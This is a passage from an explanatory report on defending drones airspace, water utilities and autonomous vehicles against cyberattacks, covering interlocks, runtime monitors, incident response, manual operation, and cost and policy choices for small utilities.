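A site that relies on remote identification alone will miss any drone that doesn't broadcast. Most detection systems therefore combine radio sensors with radar and cameras. Radar can mistake a bird for a drone, and a camera needs a clear view, so staff should confirm a detection with a second kind of sensor before they call it a drone. They should also record the time and direction and save any pictures, because the police will need evidence to find the pilot.

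### Who may stop a drone

Detecting a drone does not give a site owner the right to bring it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that destroying a drone can break US laws against destroying aircraft, while jamming it or taking over its control link can break laws on communications and computer misuse. Even tracking a drone by intercepting its signals may count as illegal surveillance.

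Until December 2025, only certain federal agencies had an exemption, and they could not meet the demand. CSIS reports that since 2018, stadiums and other venues had asked for federal help 121,000 times and received it 77 times. The SAFER SKIES Act extended the exemption to state and local police and prison agencies, under rules that took effect on 1 July 2026.

Under the rules, officers can qualify to detect drones and warn pilots through an online course, but they need two weeks of training at an FBI centre before they can disable or seize a drone in flight. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that an officer with only the online certificate may not stop a drone even in an emergency. Fully trained officers must judge that the threat is credible before acting, and their response must be proportionate. They must also tell air traffic control within five minutes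 of switching on the equipment. By July, the FBI centre had trained just 61 state and local officers.

Private owners and security contractors have none of these powers. A stadium or factory can plan in advance which police unit to call and how to move people under cover, and it can send guards to look for the pilot. World Cup officials told CSIS that they had about 90 seconds to decide how to respond after detecting a drone. Even with the legal powers, stopping a drone over a crowd is risky because it may fall on people, and jamming can disrupt emergency services' radios.

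### Restrict the drone or punish the pilot

DJI's decision started a dispute over who should keep drones out of restricted areas. DJI argues that the pilot is responsible, as aviation regulators have long held, and that none of those regulators had made geofencing compulsory after more than a decade. It also had practical complaints about its own system. A pilot with instant permission from the FAA could still have to wait while DJI reviewed a request to unlock the drone, which was a serious problem for rescue teams. DJI's map also didn't always match the official one.

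Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that "substantial evidence" over the years showed automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who don't know the rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) adds that owners of drones under 250 grams can switch off remote identification, so without geofencing those models can fly with neither safeguard.

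Engadget's example is a small DJI drone that damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. But the collision happened the week before the change, while geofencing was still in use, so it shows that geofencing did not prevent every dangerous flight. It also shows how hard it can be to trace a small drone.

Few pilots expect to be caught, which weakens enforcement. The FAA can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation, and since 2026 its policy has required legal action for flights that endanger the public or break airspace restrictions. But fines in one group of 18 cases from 2023 to 2025 ranged from $1,771 to $36,770, according to the FAA, while reports of drones near airports exceed 100 a month. If one illegal flight in 500 led to a $20,000 fine, the average penalty would be $40 per illegal flight. Fines also can't deter people who don't know their flights are illegal.

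DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the company's no-fly zones ended there. It published no comparison with that statement, and the American sightings in the table can't be used to make one because both quarters came after the change. A useful test would use detection equipment, instead of reports from the public, to compare DJI drone flights near the same airports before and after the change.

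Most offenders seem to be careless, so there is a strong case for building some restriction on where drones can fly into the product. DJI's practical complaints are reasons to improve the restriction more than to drop it. A drone could use the official map and lift the restriction as soon as the FAA approved a flight, and rescue teams could have standing permission. Making the restriction a legal requirement would answer the objection that a manufacturer shouldn't decide where people may fly, because the regulator would decide instead. Someone determined to do harm could still choose a drone without the restriction, so prisons and stadiums would still need detection and trained police.

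## Limiting physical damage when an attack succeeds

Passwords, authenticated messages and well-tested sensors all fail sometimes. The damage then depends on what the machine can physically do, which its owner can limit in advance.

### Starting from the worst outcome

Cyber-informed engineering, an approach the US Department of Energy promotes, starts with the damage an attack could do, whereas most security reviews start with how an attacker could get in. According to Idaho National Laboratory, engineers first identify the functions whose failure would be catastrophic. They then look for places where a digital system could cause that failure, through an unauthorised command, false data or a blocked control. Finally, they change the design to remove the possibility or reduce the harm.

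*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) applies this to a fictional water utility that wants to control its booster pumps through a cloud service. The utility can accept less than a day without service, but it can't afford to replace damaged equipment. Its engineers list up to five of the worst possible events and pick one to design against. They don't consider at first how likely an attack is, so the list stays valid longer than a feasibility rating would, because a newly published attack doesn't change what happens when a water main bursts.

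For example, switching a large pump on and off quickly can cause a pressure surge that bursts a pipe. A timer relay that keeps the pump off for five minutes after each stop would prevent this. An attacker could still turn the pump off, but understanding pressure surges would not help them do more harm with the switch.

The invented utility prefers protections that depend on physics, have no network connection and can be checked without a computer. It also cares about cost, because it would have to install the same protection at every pump station.

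Idaho National Laboratory (2021) describes a more elaborate method for critical infrastructure, with four phases: choose the worst events, map the systems involved, work out what information and access a saboteur would need, and add protections. Peterson (2021) was disappointed that the method's main purpose was not to reduce consequences, since its promoters had long argued that a highly skilled attacker will get in whatever the owner does. For many hazards, a small owner can go straight from the first phase to the last, because tracing a saboteur's route takes specialists and a timer relay works whichever route the attacker used.

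### A pump that cannot overdose the water

The simplest protection is to make equipment too small to do serious harm. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* gives an example from the US national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, in which the pipe that adds lye to drinking water is only big enough to deliver twice the normal amount. WaterISAC's *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* suggests sizing a chemical pump the same way, and points out that this also guards against a failed sensor.

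The concentration of a chemical in the water is

C = m / Q

where m is the mass added per hour and Q is the volume of water flowing past in that hour. Suppose a pump can deliver at most 0.3 kg of chlorine an hour into a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour. The highest possible concentration is 3 grams per cubic metre, or 3 mg per litre. The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4 mg per litre, averaged over a year. At this flow, neither a deceived dosing model nor an intruder with full control of the PLC can push the water above that figure.

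However, the pump's size limits only the mass of chlorine added per hour, so the concentration rises when the water flow falls. If the flow halves to 50 cubic metres an hour, the same pump produces 6 mg per litre. An attacker could cause this by slowing the main water pump, but low demand at night could also cause it without an attack.

The plant therefore also needs a flow interlock, a device that lets the chlorine pump run only while enough water is flowing. A paddle in the water main can hold closed a switch in the pump's power circuit. When the flow drops too low, the switch opens and the pump loses power. To keep the concentration at or below 4 mg per litre, the switch must open before the flow falls to 300 / 4 = 75 cubic metres an hour. Engineers should set the switch to open at a somewhat higher flow to allow for error.

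This interlock is hardwired, meaning it works through wires and relays, without a program. Some similar designs are less secure than they look. A presentation from the American Public Works Association proposes a pressure switch after each pump, wired to the pump's controller. If the switch only sends a reading to a program, someone who changes the program can make the controller ignore it. To prevent this, the switch should cut the motor's power directly.

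The cap on chlorine has drawbacks:

- It assumes a certain strength of solution. A delivery twice as strong would double the maximum dose.
- At a flow of 200 cubic metres an hour, the pump could provide only 1.5 mg per litre, which may not be enough to disinfect the water. A second pump of the same size would solve this if its own flow switch let it run only above 150 cubic metres an hour. Together the pumps would still produce at most 4 mg per litre.
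- It does nothing about too little chlorine. For that, the plant needs something like a separate analyser that closes the outlet valve when the chlorine level drops.

To test the protection, an engineer can fill the dosing line with plain water, command full speed and measure what the pump delivers. The engineer then reduces the main flow and confirms that the pump stops even though the operator screen is still sending a run command.

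WaterISAC, the water industry's security body, recommends independent cyber-physical safety systems to all its members in *12 Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2024). They are less common in practice. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals across many industries, and only 29% reported using cyber-informed engineering to identify or protect their most critical functions.

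### Monitors that can overrule a model

Size limits don't suit every machine. A car has to be able to travel fast enough to hit someone hard, so its protection has to depend on the situation, which usually requires another computer.

In a hazardous plant, a separate safety controller with its own sensors limits physical damage. It is programmable, so it can handle conditions too complicated for a relay, but an attacker may be able to reprogram it. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which caused a shutdown. That took far more skill than a low-skill attacker has, but a safety controller would be easier to reach and reprogram if it shared a network with the plant's other equipment and its program were unlocked.

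A runtime monitor applies the same idea to a learned model. It checks each action the model proposes against a rule simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. If the action breaks the rule, the monitor switches control to a simple backup, such as a program that only brakes. It has to switch early enough for the backup to prevent the harm.

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the stopping distance is

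d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes respond and a the deceleration. At 15 metres a second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking. The total is about 26 metres, so the monitor must act before the obstacle is that close.

In practice, the threshold should be larger. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 1.5 metres between checks. Adding that distance and a possible 2-metre error in the distance reading raises the threshold to about 30 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the basic stopping distance alone is 45 metres. But a longer threshold causes more unnecessary braking, so the monitor should adjust it to the speed and the road surface.

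A monitor can't do its job if it relies on the sensor that the attacker has deceived. In the lidar tests by Sato and colleagues, an attack hid a pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away. Suppose that the driving model and the monitor both use that lidar. Neither detects anything at 30 metres, and when the obstacle appears at 20, the monitor brakes immediately. The car uses 7.5 of those metres before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at

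√(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5) ≈ 8.7 metres a second

or about 31 km/h. If the obstacle never appears in the lidar data, the car hits it at full speed. The monitor's rule and its software were correct in both cases. A radar that detected the obstacle at 30 metres would have let the same monitor stop the car in time.

The chlorine interlock could fail in the same way. If it used the same flow reading as the dosing model, an attacker could falsify that reading to show 100 cubic metres an hour when the true flow was 50. The model would keep dosing, the interlock would allow it, and the water would reach 6 mg per litre.

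Two sensors may also share a less obvious dependency, such as a power supply or a network cable. An engineer can trace each of the monitor's inputs back to its source, then falsify the model's inputs one at a time in a test copy and check that the monitor still responds. The monitor also needs its own connection to the brakes, because an attacker who controls the driving computer can block any command that passes through it.

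### Choosing a safe state

When a monitor intervenes, it usually stops the machine. But the false alarm on Taiwan's railway and the blocking of robotaxis show that stopping may be what an attacker wants. Stopping can also create a new danger, since a car may stop on a level crossing, and a legged robot that loses power on a staircase may fall on someone.

Engineers can choose between stopping, slowing and continuing in a reduced mode by asking the same questions for each place or phase of work:

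1. Which sensors and controls can the machine still trust? Rule out any option that needs the others.
2. What is the worst that each remaining option could cause if the danger is real? What if an attacker triggered the alarm to force that response?
3. How long does the option stay safe, and can help arrive before then?

They should then choose the option with the least serious worst case. Averages are a poor guide because an attacker can wait until the car is on a level crossing, even if faults rarely happen there.

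| Situation | Danger of stopping at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing readings disagree, and the plant has hours of treated water in storage | Small until the storage runs low | Stop treatment and test a sample |
| A car loses its lidar in a fast motorway lane | A collision from behind | Slow down and leave the road at the first safe place |
| A pump station with no storage loses its network | Low pressure and possible contamination | Run at a fixed speed with a hardwired pressure limit |
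| A legged robot receives a suspicious order on a staircase | A fall | Reach level ground, sit down and refuse new tasks |

When a vehicle slows down, it should be able to stop within the distance that its remaining sensors can cover. Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

If the car's only trustworthy sensor has a range of 10 metres, the car should go no faster than about 8.4 metres a second, or 30 km/h, on a dry road. That may be dangerously slow on a motorway, so the car should drive this way only to reach a place where it can stop.

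A water plant can stop more safely if it has stored water. A tower holding 400 cubic metres can supply customers for ten hours if they use 40 cubic metres an hour, or for 20 hours if they halve their use, though the town should keep some water for fighting fires. Braham's water tower provided this kind of buffer in the July 2026 attacks.

A fallback also needs a rule for when it ends. If the machine restarts automatically whenever the alarm clears, an attacker can make it stop and start repeatedly. A person should check the cause of the alarm before a car or a chemical pump returns to normal operation.

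### Detecting and isolating the attack

Once the equipment is in a safe state, staff have to regain control of it. Staff at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people, had to do this after a ransomware attack on 14 March 2026. StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack* reports that the attack hit a server that shows the plant's gauge readings on one screen. The attackers left a message but didn't demand a specific sum, and the city paid nothing.

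Detection is usually harder. Control Global's *Water utilities make water, not packets* describes a pump-station failure at the Clayton County Water Authority that caused low pressure and a precautionary boil-water notice. The failure first looked like an ordinary fault, but the authority later said it was investigating unauthorised cyber activity. According to Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, 30% of the company's incident-response cases in 2025 began with an unexplained operating problem, and 23% began with ransomware. In the company's practice exercises, 82% of owners had no clear criteria for when an odd reading should lead to a security investigation. The figures come from Dragos' own clients, so they may not apply to other plants.

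An owner can write such criteria in an afternoon. Staff might call for an investigation if the readings on a screen and a physical gauge differ by more than 5%, if a set point changes and nobody on shift changed it, or if two unrelated devices fail within an hour. Network monitoring can provide more warning signs.

The next step is to cut the attacker's access. In Minot, staff unplugged the server. A larger system needs a plan, and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners recommends isolating a plant in stages. In its example, an electricity company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. It first blocks access for remote workers, then from its own offices. Next it cuts every link between office and plant networks, then the less important links between plant networks. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely.

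The guidance recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems at once. A partial test can miss a dependency, such as a plant computer that checks passwords with a server in the office. Isolation stops automatic updates and makes staff rely more on USB drives, which can carry malicious software into the plant.

Staff should start preserving evidence before they repair anything. If it is safe, they can unplug an affected computer's network cable but leave its power on, because evidence in its memory disappears when it shuts down. Dragos warns that network traffic and changes in equipment may leave no trace unless something was recording them at the time, so the owner needs to be copying logs to a separate machine before any attack. Handwritten notes of what staff saw and did, with times, help investigators match the logs to the physical process. In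 Minot, the attackers' message went to the FBI, according to The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*.

Minot's city manager, Tom Joyce, later regretted not gathering a crisis team sooner. He wanted the police chief, senior officials and the public information officer working from the same facts immediately.

### Running by hand

Minot's staff ran the plant manually for about 16 hours, visiting gauges more often than usual. They kept the water safe and maintained the right pressure in the storage tanks, which were their two goals according to The Record.

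A city spokesperson told StateScoop that staff usually read the gauges by hand anyway, only less often, which made the task easier. The attack took away a display, and the reports don't mention anyone losing control of pumps or valves. Braham's staff had a harder problem because their pump had stopped. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* (2026) reports that they took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

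Losing a display can still be serious at a plant where staff depend on it more. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* reports that in many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025, attackers disabled supporting computers without touching a controller, which left operators unable to see or manage the process.

Sixteen hours is also short compared with what governments now ask owners to prepare for. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants critical infrastructure operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". Staffing is likely to be the first problem. Suppose a utility has eight sites, each needs a visit every two hours, and each visit takes half an hour with travel. That is four hours of work every two hours, so two people must be making these visits at all times. Covering 16 hours takes four eight-hour shifts. Covering a week takes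 42 shifts, which requires at least nine people working up to five shifts each, in addition to the staff who run the main plant.

Another water plant needed round-the-clock staffing, overtime and help from retired operators after an attack, according to the Cowley Post. The city also spent about $105,000 on replacement servers, software and technical support, and nearly $59,000 on forensic analysis, legal advice and communication with the attackers.

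### How often utilities practise

Many utilities say they can operate manually, but fewer seem to practise regularly. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which 61% of water facilities had confirmed by testing that they could operate without their usual control screens. The other 39% either couldn't or weren't sure.

The best figures on frequency come from an older survey, *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey* (Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona), which 105 utilities answered in December 2021.

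| How often the utility practises manual operation | Number of utilities |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 6 |
| Monthly | 14 |
| Quarterly | 6 |
| Yearly | 15 |
| Other | 20 |

Only 26 of the 105 reported practising at least every three months. The true share across the state was probably lower, because just 7% of utilities responded, and Hildick-Smith and colleagues suspect that these were the most interested in security. Some may also have counted practice on only part of the system, or breakdowns that forced them to work by hand.

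Hildick-Smith and colleagues point out that "manual" controls may be buttons on a local panel that works through a networked PLC. If an attacker has locked or reprogrammed that PLC, the buttons may do nothing. A useful drill therefore disconnects the PLC under controlled conditions to test whether staff can still start the pump and open the valves.

At a plant like Hwaseong, the drill should also include a shift without the dosing model. Staff would test the water, work out a dose and set the pump themselves. The supervisor can compare their doses with those the model would have calculated to check whether they have kept the skill.

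### Restoring from known-good copies

A backup is useful only if it dates from before the attack and works. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, notes that many owners have copies of their servers and controllers but have never checked that the copies match a working state of the plant. In Christopher's survey, 66% of organisations had backup or recovery procedures for OT, but only 33% tested or simulated recovery. Among those that had an incident, 19% took more than a month to fix it after containing it.

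Owners should keep several dated backups offline, since an intruder may have been inside for months before anyone noticed. They should also save a copy of each affected machine before wiping it, to preserve the evidence. A full rehearsal is rarely possible while a plant is running, but the SANS Institute suggests using maintenance periods.

After an attack, engineers can restore and test the interlocks and safety controllers first, because an ordinary controller that restarts before them could move equipment with nothing to stop it. The ordinary controllers come next, then the operator screens. Engineers should compare each screen with a physical gauge before relying on it. Connections to the office and to outside contractors come last, after the owner has closed the attacker's way in and changed the passwords.

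Engineers also need a known-good copy of any learned model. If the model retrained on false readings during the attack, they should restore an earlier version and remove those readings from the training data. They can then let the restored model recommend doses for a few days, with an operator approving each one, before it controls the pump again.

When StateScoop reported on the attack the following month, Minot's water treatment plant was using an old server for its readings while staff prepared a new one. Minot Daily News' *City water treatment plant targeted by ransomware* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the incident to find ways to improve its training, communication and system design.

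## Choosing defences on a small budget

A review like the one in Minot can suggest more improvements than a small utility can afford. The utility can rank them by the expected loss each avoids per dollar spent.

### Loss avoided per dollar

If a measure lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from p₁ to p₂, and a successful attack would cost L, the expected saving each year is

S = (p₁ − p₂) × L

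In a hypothetical example, an attack would cost a small utility $1 million. Taking the controllers off the internet and setting proper passwords costs $5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 5% to 1%, which reduces the expected loss by $40,000 a year. Monitoring the network costs another $60,000 a year and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.6%, which reduces the expected loss by a further $4,000 a year.

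Some measures reduce the loss from an attack instead of the chance of one. Suppose practising manual operation and testing backups costs $2,000 a year and halves the loss. With a 1% chance of an attack each year, that saves an average of $5,000 a year. The table compares the small utility with a plant where an attack would cost $50 million, assuming for simplicity that each measure costs the same at both.

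| Measure (invented figures) | Yearly cost | Yearly saving, $1 million loss | Saving per dollar | Yearly saving, $50 million loss | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection and passwords | $5,000 | $40,000 | $8.00 | $2 million | $400 |
| Manual drills and tested backups | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2.50 | $250,000 | $125 |
| Monitoring | $60,000 | $4,000 | $0.07 | $200,000 | $3.33 |

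The defences rank in the same order at both plants, because a larger loss increases every saving by the same proportion. But the small utility should stop after the drills, while the large plant should also buy monitoring.

The order can change when one owner has several sites. Suppose the owner of the large plant also runs a remote pump station where an attack would cost $100,000. Disconnection and passwords there would save $4,000 a year at a cost of $5,000, or 80 cents saved per dollar spent, so monitoring the large plant should come first. This assumes that attackers can't reach the large plant through the pump station. If they can, the possible loss from an attack on the pump station includes the plant's $50 million.

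The savings also overlap. Once drills have halved the loss, monitoring saves only half as much as it would alone, which is $2,000 at the small utility and $100,000 at the large plant. An owner should therefore recalculate what the remaining defences would save after each purchase.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack precisely. A feasibility rating doesn't provide it, because the rating measures how easy an attack is, not how many people will try it. It can help to calculate the loss at which a measure would pay for itself. In this example, that loss is $125,000 for disconnection and passwords (5,000 / 0.04) and $15 million for monitoring (60,000 / 0.004). An owner who can't estimate a loss exactly may still be confident that it is well above or below $15 million.

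A defence that removes a 1% chance of losing $50 million has the same expected savings as one that prevents a certain loss of $500,000. But a town that could never recover from losing $50 million may reasonably pay more than $500,000 for the first defence.

### What real attacks and defences cost

A ransomware attack on the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024 cost the city about $165,000 plus overtime, according to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026). The water supply never failed, but the cost still exceeded the hypothetical $125,000 threshold. Basic measures can therefore be worth buying even for a utility that expects to keep the water running by hand.

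The price of a defence can be misleading if it leaves out labour. In Concord, New Hampshire, remote and automated operation lets the water treatment plant run with less than half the staff it would otherwise need, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026). Cutting every remote connection there would add far more in wages than a secure gateway for remote work would cost. Sabin adds that testing and upgrading industrial systems can interrupt services, which a supplier's quote won't show.

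Small utilities are also short of staff. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Philip Stupak, a former White House cybersecurity official, as saying that such utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles. Arkansas City has one person on its IT team, while the utility serving Kansas City, Kansas, has 43.

### Which basic measures matter most

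The number of published warnings about a product is a poor guide to where to spend money. The security firm Securin compared warnings about water equipment with actual attacks, as reported in TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. The manufacturer Advantech had 48 relevant warnings and the most critical flaws, but none of those flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Unitronics had only two warnings, yet attackers took over at least 75 of its controllers in 2023 and 2024 through default or missing passwords.

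The July 2026 attackers didn't need software flaws either. Almost four months later, on 17 November, Securin found 791 controllers of one older Rockwell model still reachable from the internet. Some may not belong to water utilities, but they show how often owners skip the cheapest defence, taking controllers off the internet.

This evidence shows how attackers got in, but not how many attacks each measure would prevent, because some attackers would have tried another way in. The best test would compare similar utilities with and without the measures, as insurers compared Hyundai and Kia vehicles with and without the software update.

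Experience with volunteers suggests that people without security training can put basic defences in place if someone helps them. Cybersecurity Dive describes DEF CON Franklin, a programme that since late 2024 has sent volunteer security experts to small water utilities to help them change default passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication, map networks and write plans for responding to an attack. Almost none of the utilities had such a plan. In Wilder, Idaho, a town of about 1,500 people, the superintendent of public works completed a volunteer's list of improvements after a few meetings, then showed officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multi-factor authentication. The programme has not shown that it prevented any attacks.

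### Whether prevention is enough

Dragos argues that preventive measures remain necessary but that relying on them alone will become less effective as AI models improve. Owners also need to see what is happening on their industrial networks and respond to intruders. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly argues in SC Media that governments should help local teams contain breaches and keep services running. Illumio sells software for containing breaches, so, like Dragos, it has a commercial interest in this view.

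The Arkansas City attack gives some support for using a monitoring service. The intruders were in the plant's systems for three or four days before the ransom note appeared, which would have given such a service time to raise an alarm.

That doesn't settle whether a small utility should buy monitoring. In the invented example, monitoring removes 40% of the remaining risk. If AI doubled that risk from 1% to 2% a year, monitoring would save $8,000, far less than its $60,000 price. The purchase would break even only if the risk reached 15% a year. Manual drills and tested backups are a cheaper way to prepare for attacks that prevention doesn't stop, and a small utility should usually start with them. Because they halve the loss, adding monitoring then makes sense only if the utility can share it with others for less than about $2,000 a year, including its own staff's time on alarms.

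### Why the utility's own sums can mislead

A utility doesn't bear all the harm from an attack. Suppose the utility bears $1 million of the $50 million loss and its customers bear $49 million, through illness and closed businesses. Monitoring would save the community $200,000 a year but would save the utility only $4,000. The utility would have no financial reason to buy it, even though the community would gain more than three times its cost.

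Governments can try to close that gap by placing duties on manufacturers or operators, or by paying for shared services.

### Duties on manufacturers

A manufacturer can fix a weakness once for every customer, usually more cheaply than the customers could. But a late fix may reach only some customers, as happened with Hyundai and Kia's software update.

Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products. Each unit must have its own password or let the user choose one. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law covers a robot vacuum but not controllers sold only to industry, such as those that attackers took over at water utilities.

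The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers both industrial and consumer products. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that manufacturers will have to build security into design, development and maintenance, and that some products may need an independent assessment before sale. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month.

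Sources differ on how long manufacturers must keep fixing flaws. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the responsibility as lasting for a product's full operational life. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, citing Commission guidance from July 2026, says it lasts only for the support period, although the reporting duty continues afterwards. This matters for a plant that keeps a controller for decades, so a buyer should get the support end date in the contract and budget for a replacement.

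For cars, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life before they can get a new vehicle type approved. In the EU, it has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system, so American buyers benefit only if a manufacturer builds the same protections into the cars it sells there.

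Manufacturers shouldn't sell thousands of units with the same password, even though they don't control how customers install their products. A controller with a unique password is still at risk if a contractor connects it to an open modem and writes the password on the cabinet. Compliance will also raise prices for buyers. These are good reasons not to rely on manufacturers alone. More importantly, product rules do little for equipment already in use, which is most of what a small utility owns.

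### Duties on operators

Operators decide what to connect and whether to change a password, so inspecting operators can catch mistakes that product rules miss. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried this in March 2023, when it told states to include cybersecurity in sanitary surveys, the inspections that drinking water utilities undergo every three years.

Three states challenged the requirement in court. Two trade groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined them and asked for a pause. On 12 July, a federal appeals court paused the requirement until it could decide whether the requirement was lawful (ASDWA, *EPA’s Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order*, 2023). EPA withdrew the requirement that October and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily (EPA, 2023). The agency's page *Cybersecurity in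 Sanitary Surveys* still listed the requirement as withdrawn in March 2026.

NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) explains that water associations had argued the surveys would be ineffective and would burden both utilities and states. But after the July 2026 attacks, AWWA (2026) repeated its support for national minimum requirements, provided that water professionals help write them and that they allow for differences between utilities.

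FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) describes two approaches to protecting water utilities that Congress is considering. The industry wants a new organisation to develop and oversee standards, mainly for utilities that serve at least 3,300 people. The proposed Water Cyber Shield Act would have the EPA set standards, assess utilities and require them to correct serious weaknesses. A 2018 law already requires drinking water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cybersecurity. About 90% of utilities are smaller than that, so the existing law and the industry's plan both leave out most utilities.

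Leaving them out is partly a response to a serious objection. John Watters, head of the security firm iCounter, told SC Media that utilities receive advisories to patch immediately, divide their networks and install specialist monitoring, but that a typical utility has one IT worker for everything "from email to the PLCs". Cybersecurity Dive describes a utility with only two employees, and fining utilities like these would not give them more staff.

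A short legal duty could answer much of this objection. For example, the law could require every utility to show once a year that no controller can be reached from the public internet, that no default password works and that staff have run the plant by hand. One worker could do this with a day or two of outside help. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, based on a pilot with utilities, also recommends adding cybersecurity to operators' licence training. That would reach the people who run small plants, who may never read an advisory.

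### Shared public services

Shared services spread the cost of scarce experts. One regional team can watch dozens of networks, and a specialist who has secured one model of controller can secure the same model at another site much faster. Watters wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional coordination, because most small utilities "can't and won't" build their own security programmes.

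Even modest membership fees keep small utilities out of WaterISAC, which shares warnings about attacks. FDD reports that only 1% of community drinking water systems belong, because the fees are too high for small operators. A bill to subsidise membership has stalled. Even with a subsidy, a utility would gain little from the warnings if it had nobody free to act on them.

One objection is that public funding is unreliable. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the US government spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would normally lead such work. Another objection is that free help might encourage owners to neglect cheap precautions. A programme could prevent that by helping a utility disconnect exposed controllers before offering it monitoring.

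Taxpayers may also ask why they should protect someone else's water. At the conference that MeriTalk covered, participants suggested incentives for data-centre companies to share the costs, since their cooling depends on local water supplies. That would help only towns with a data centre. Jake Braun, who founded DEF CON Franklin, thinks the federal government will eventually have to pay. Congress already funds technical help for rural water systems, so it could expand an existing contract instead of creating a new agency.

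### Assistance programmes begun in 2026

Governments, security groups and AI companies all started or expanded programmes in 2026.

| Programme | What it offers | Scale or results |
|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center, August | Free monitoring and advice for water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | Utilities in 26 states by November |
| Project Watershed 250, August | Free assessments, repairs and defensive tools in a six-month Texas pilot | Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems |
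| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | Subsidised AI models, training and technical support | $1 billion commitment, worldwide |
| Anthropic's programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Credits for using Claude | Up to $15 million in total, and up to $100,000 for a smaller government |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, October | Free monitoring software, hardware, installation and training | About $10 million for up to 500 utilities |

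The Water Watch Center, run by the National Rural Water Association with DEF CON Franklin, has the clearest early results. It pays security firms to serve water utilities (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). This is a fast start for a three-month-old service, but more than 45,000 systems are small enough to qualify. The organisers have enough money for current operations but would need far more to reach tens of thousands of utilities.

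FDD says the Franklin project recruited nearly 450 experts, while Cybersecurity Dive reports that it had sent 27 of them to 21 utilities and was still working with six, so a lack of volunteers does not seem to be the main obstacle. Some utilities dropped out because they were busy dealing with lead pipes or chemical contamination. Connecting utilities to the monitoring services was also one of the most expensive parts of the work.

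"Free" offers can have hidden costs. Franklin reviewed security companies' offers to water utilities and found most of them useless. Some required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret. The new foundation avoids some of these costs by including hardware and installation. Its founders, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026), say that more than 50,000 utilities have revenues low enough to qualify, so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them. The budget averages $20,000 per utility, and covering them all at that rate would cost about $1 billion.

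The AI companies' programmes are larger in dollar terms, but much of the money is access to their own products. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) says participants will be able to review old code, investigate suspicious activity and rank risks. Ranking risks could help a lone IT worker pick out the few advisories that apply to the plant's equipment. Axios adds that many organisations need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. Neither OpenAI's programme nor the Anthropic credits reported by StateScoop address that shortage.

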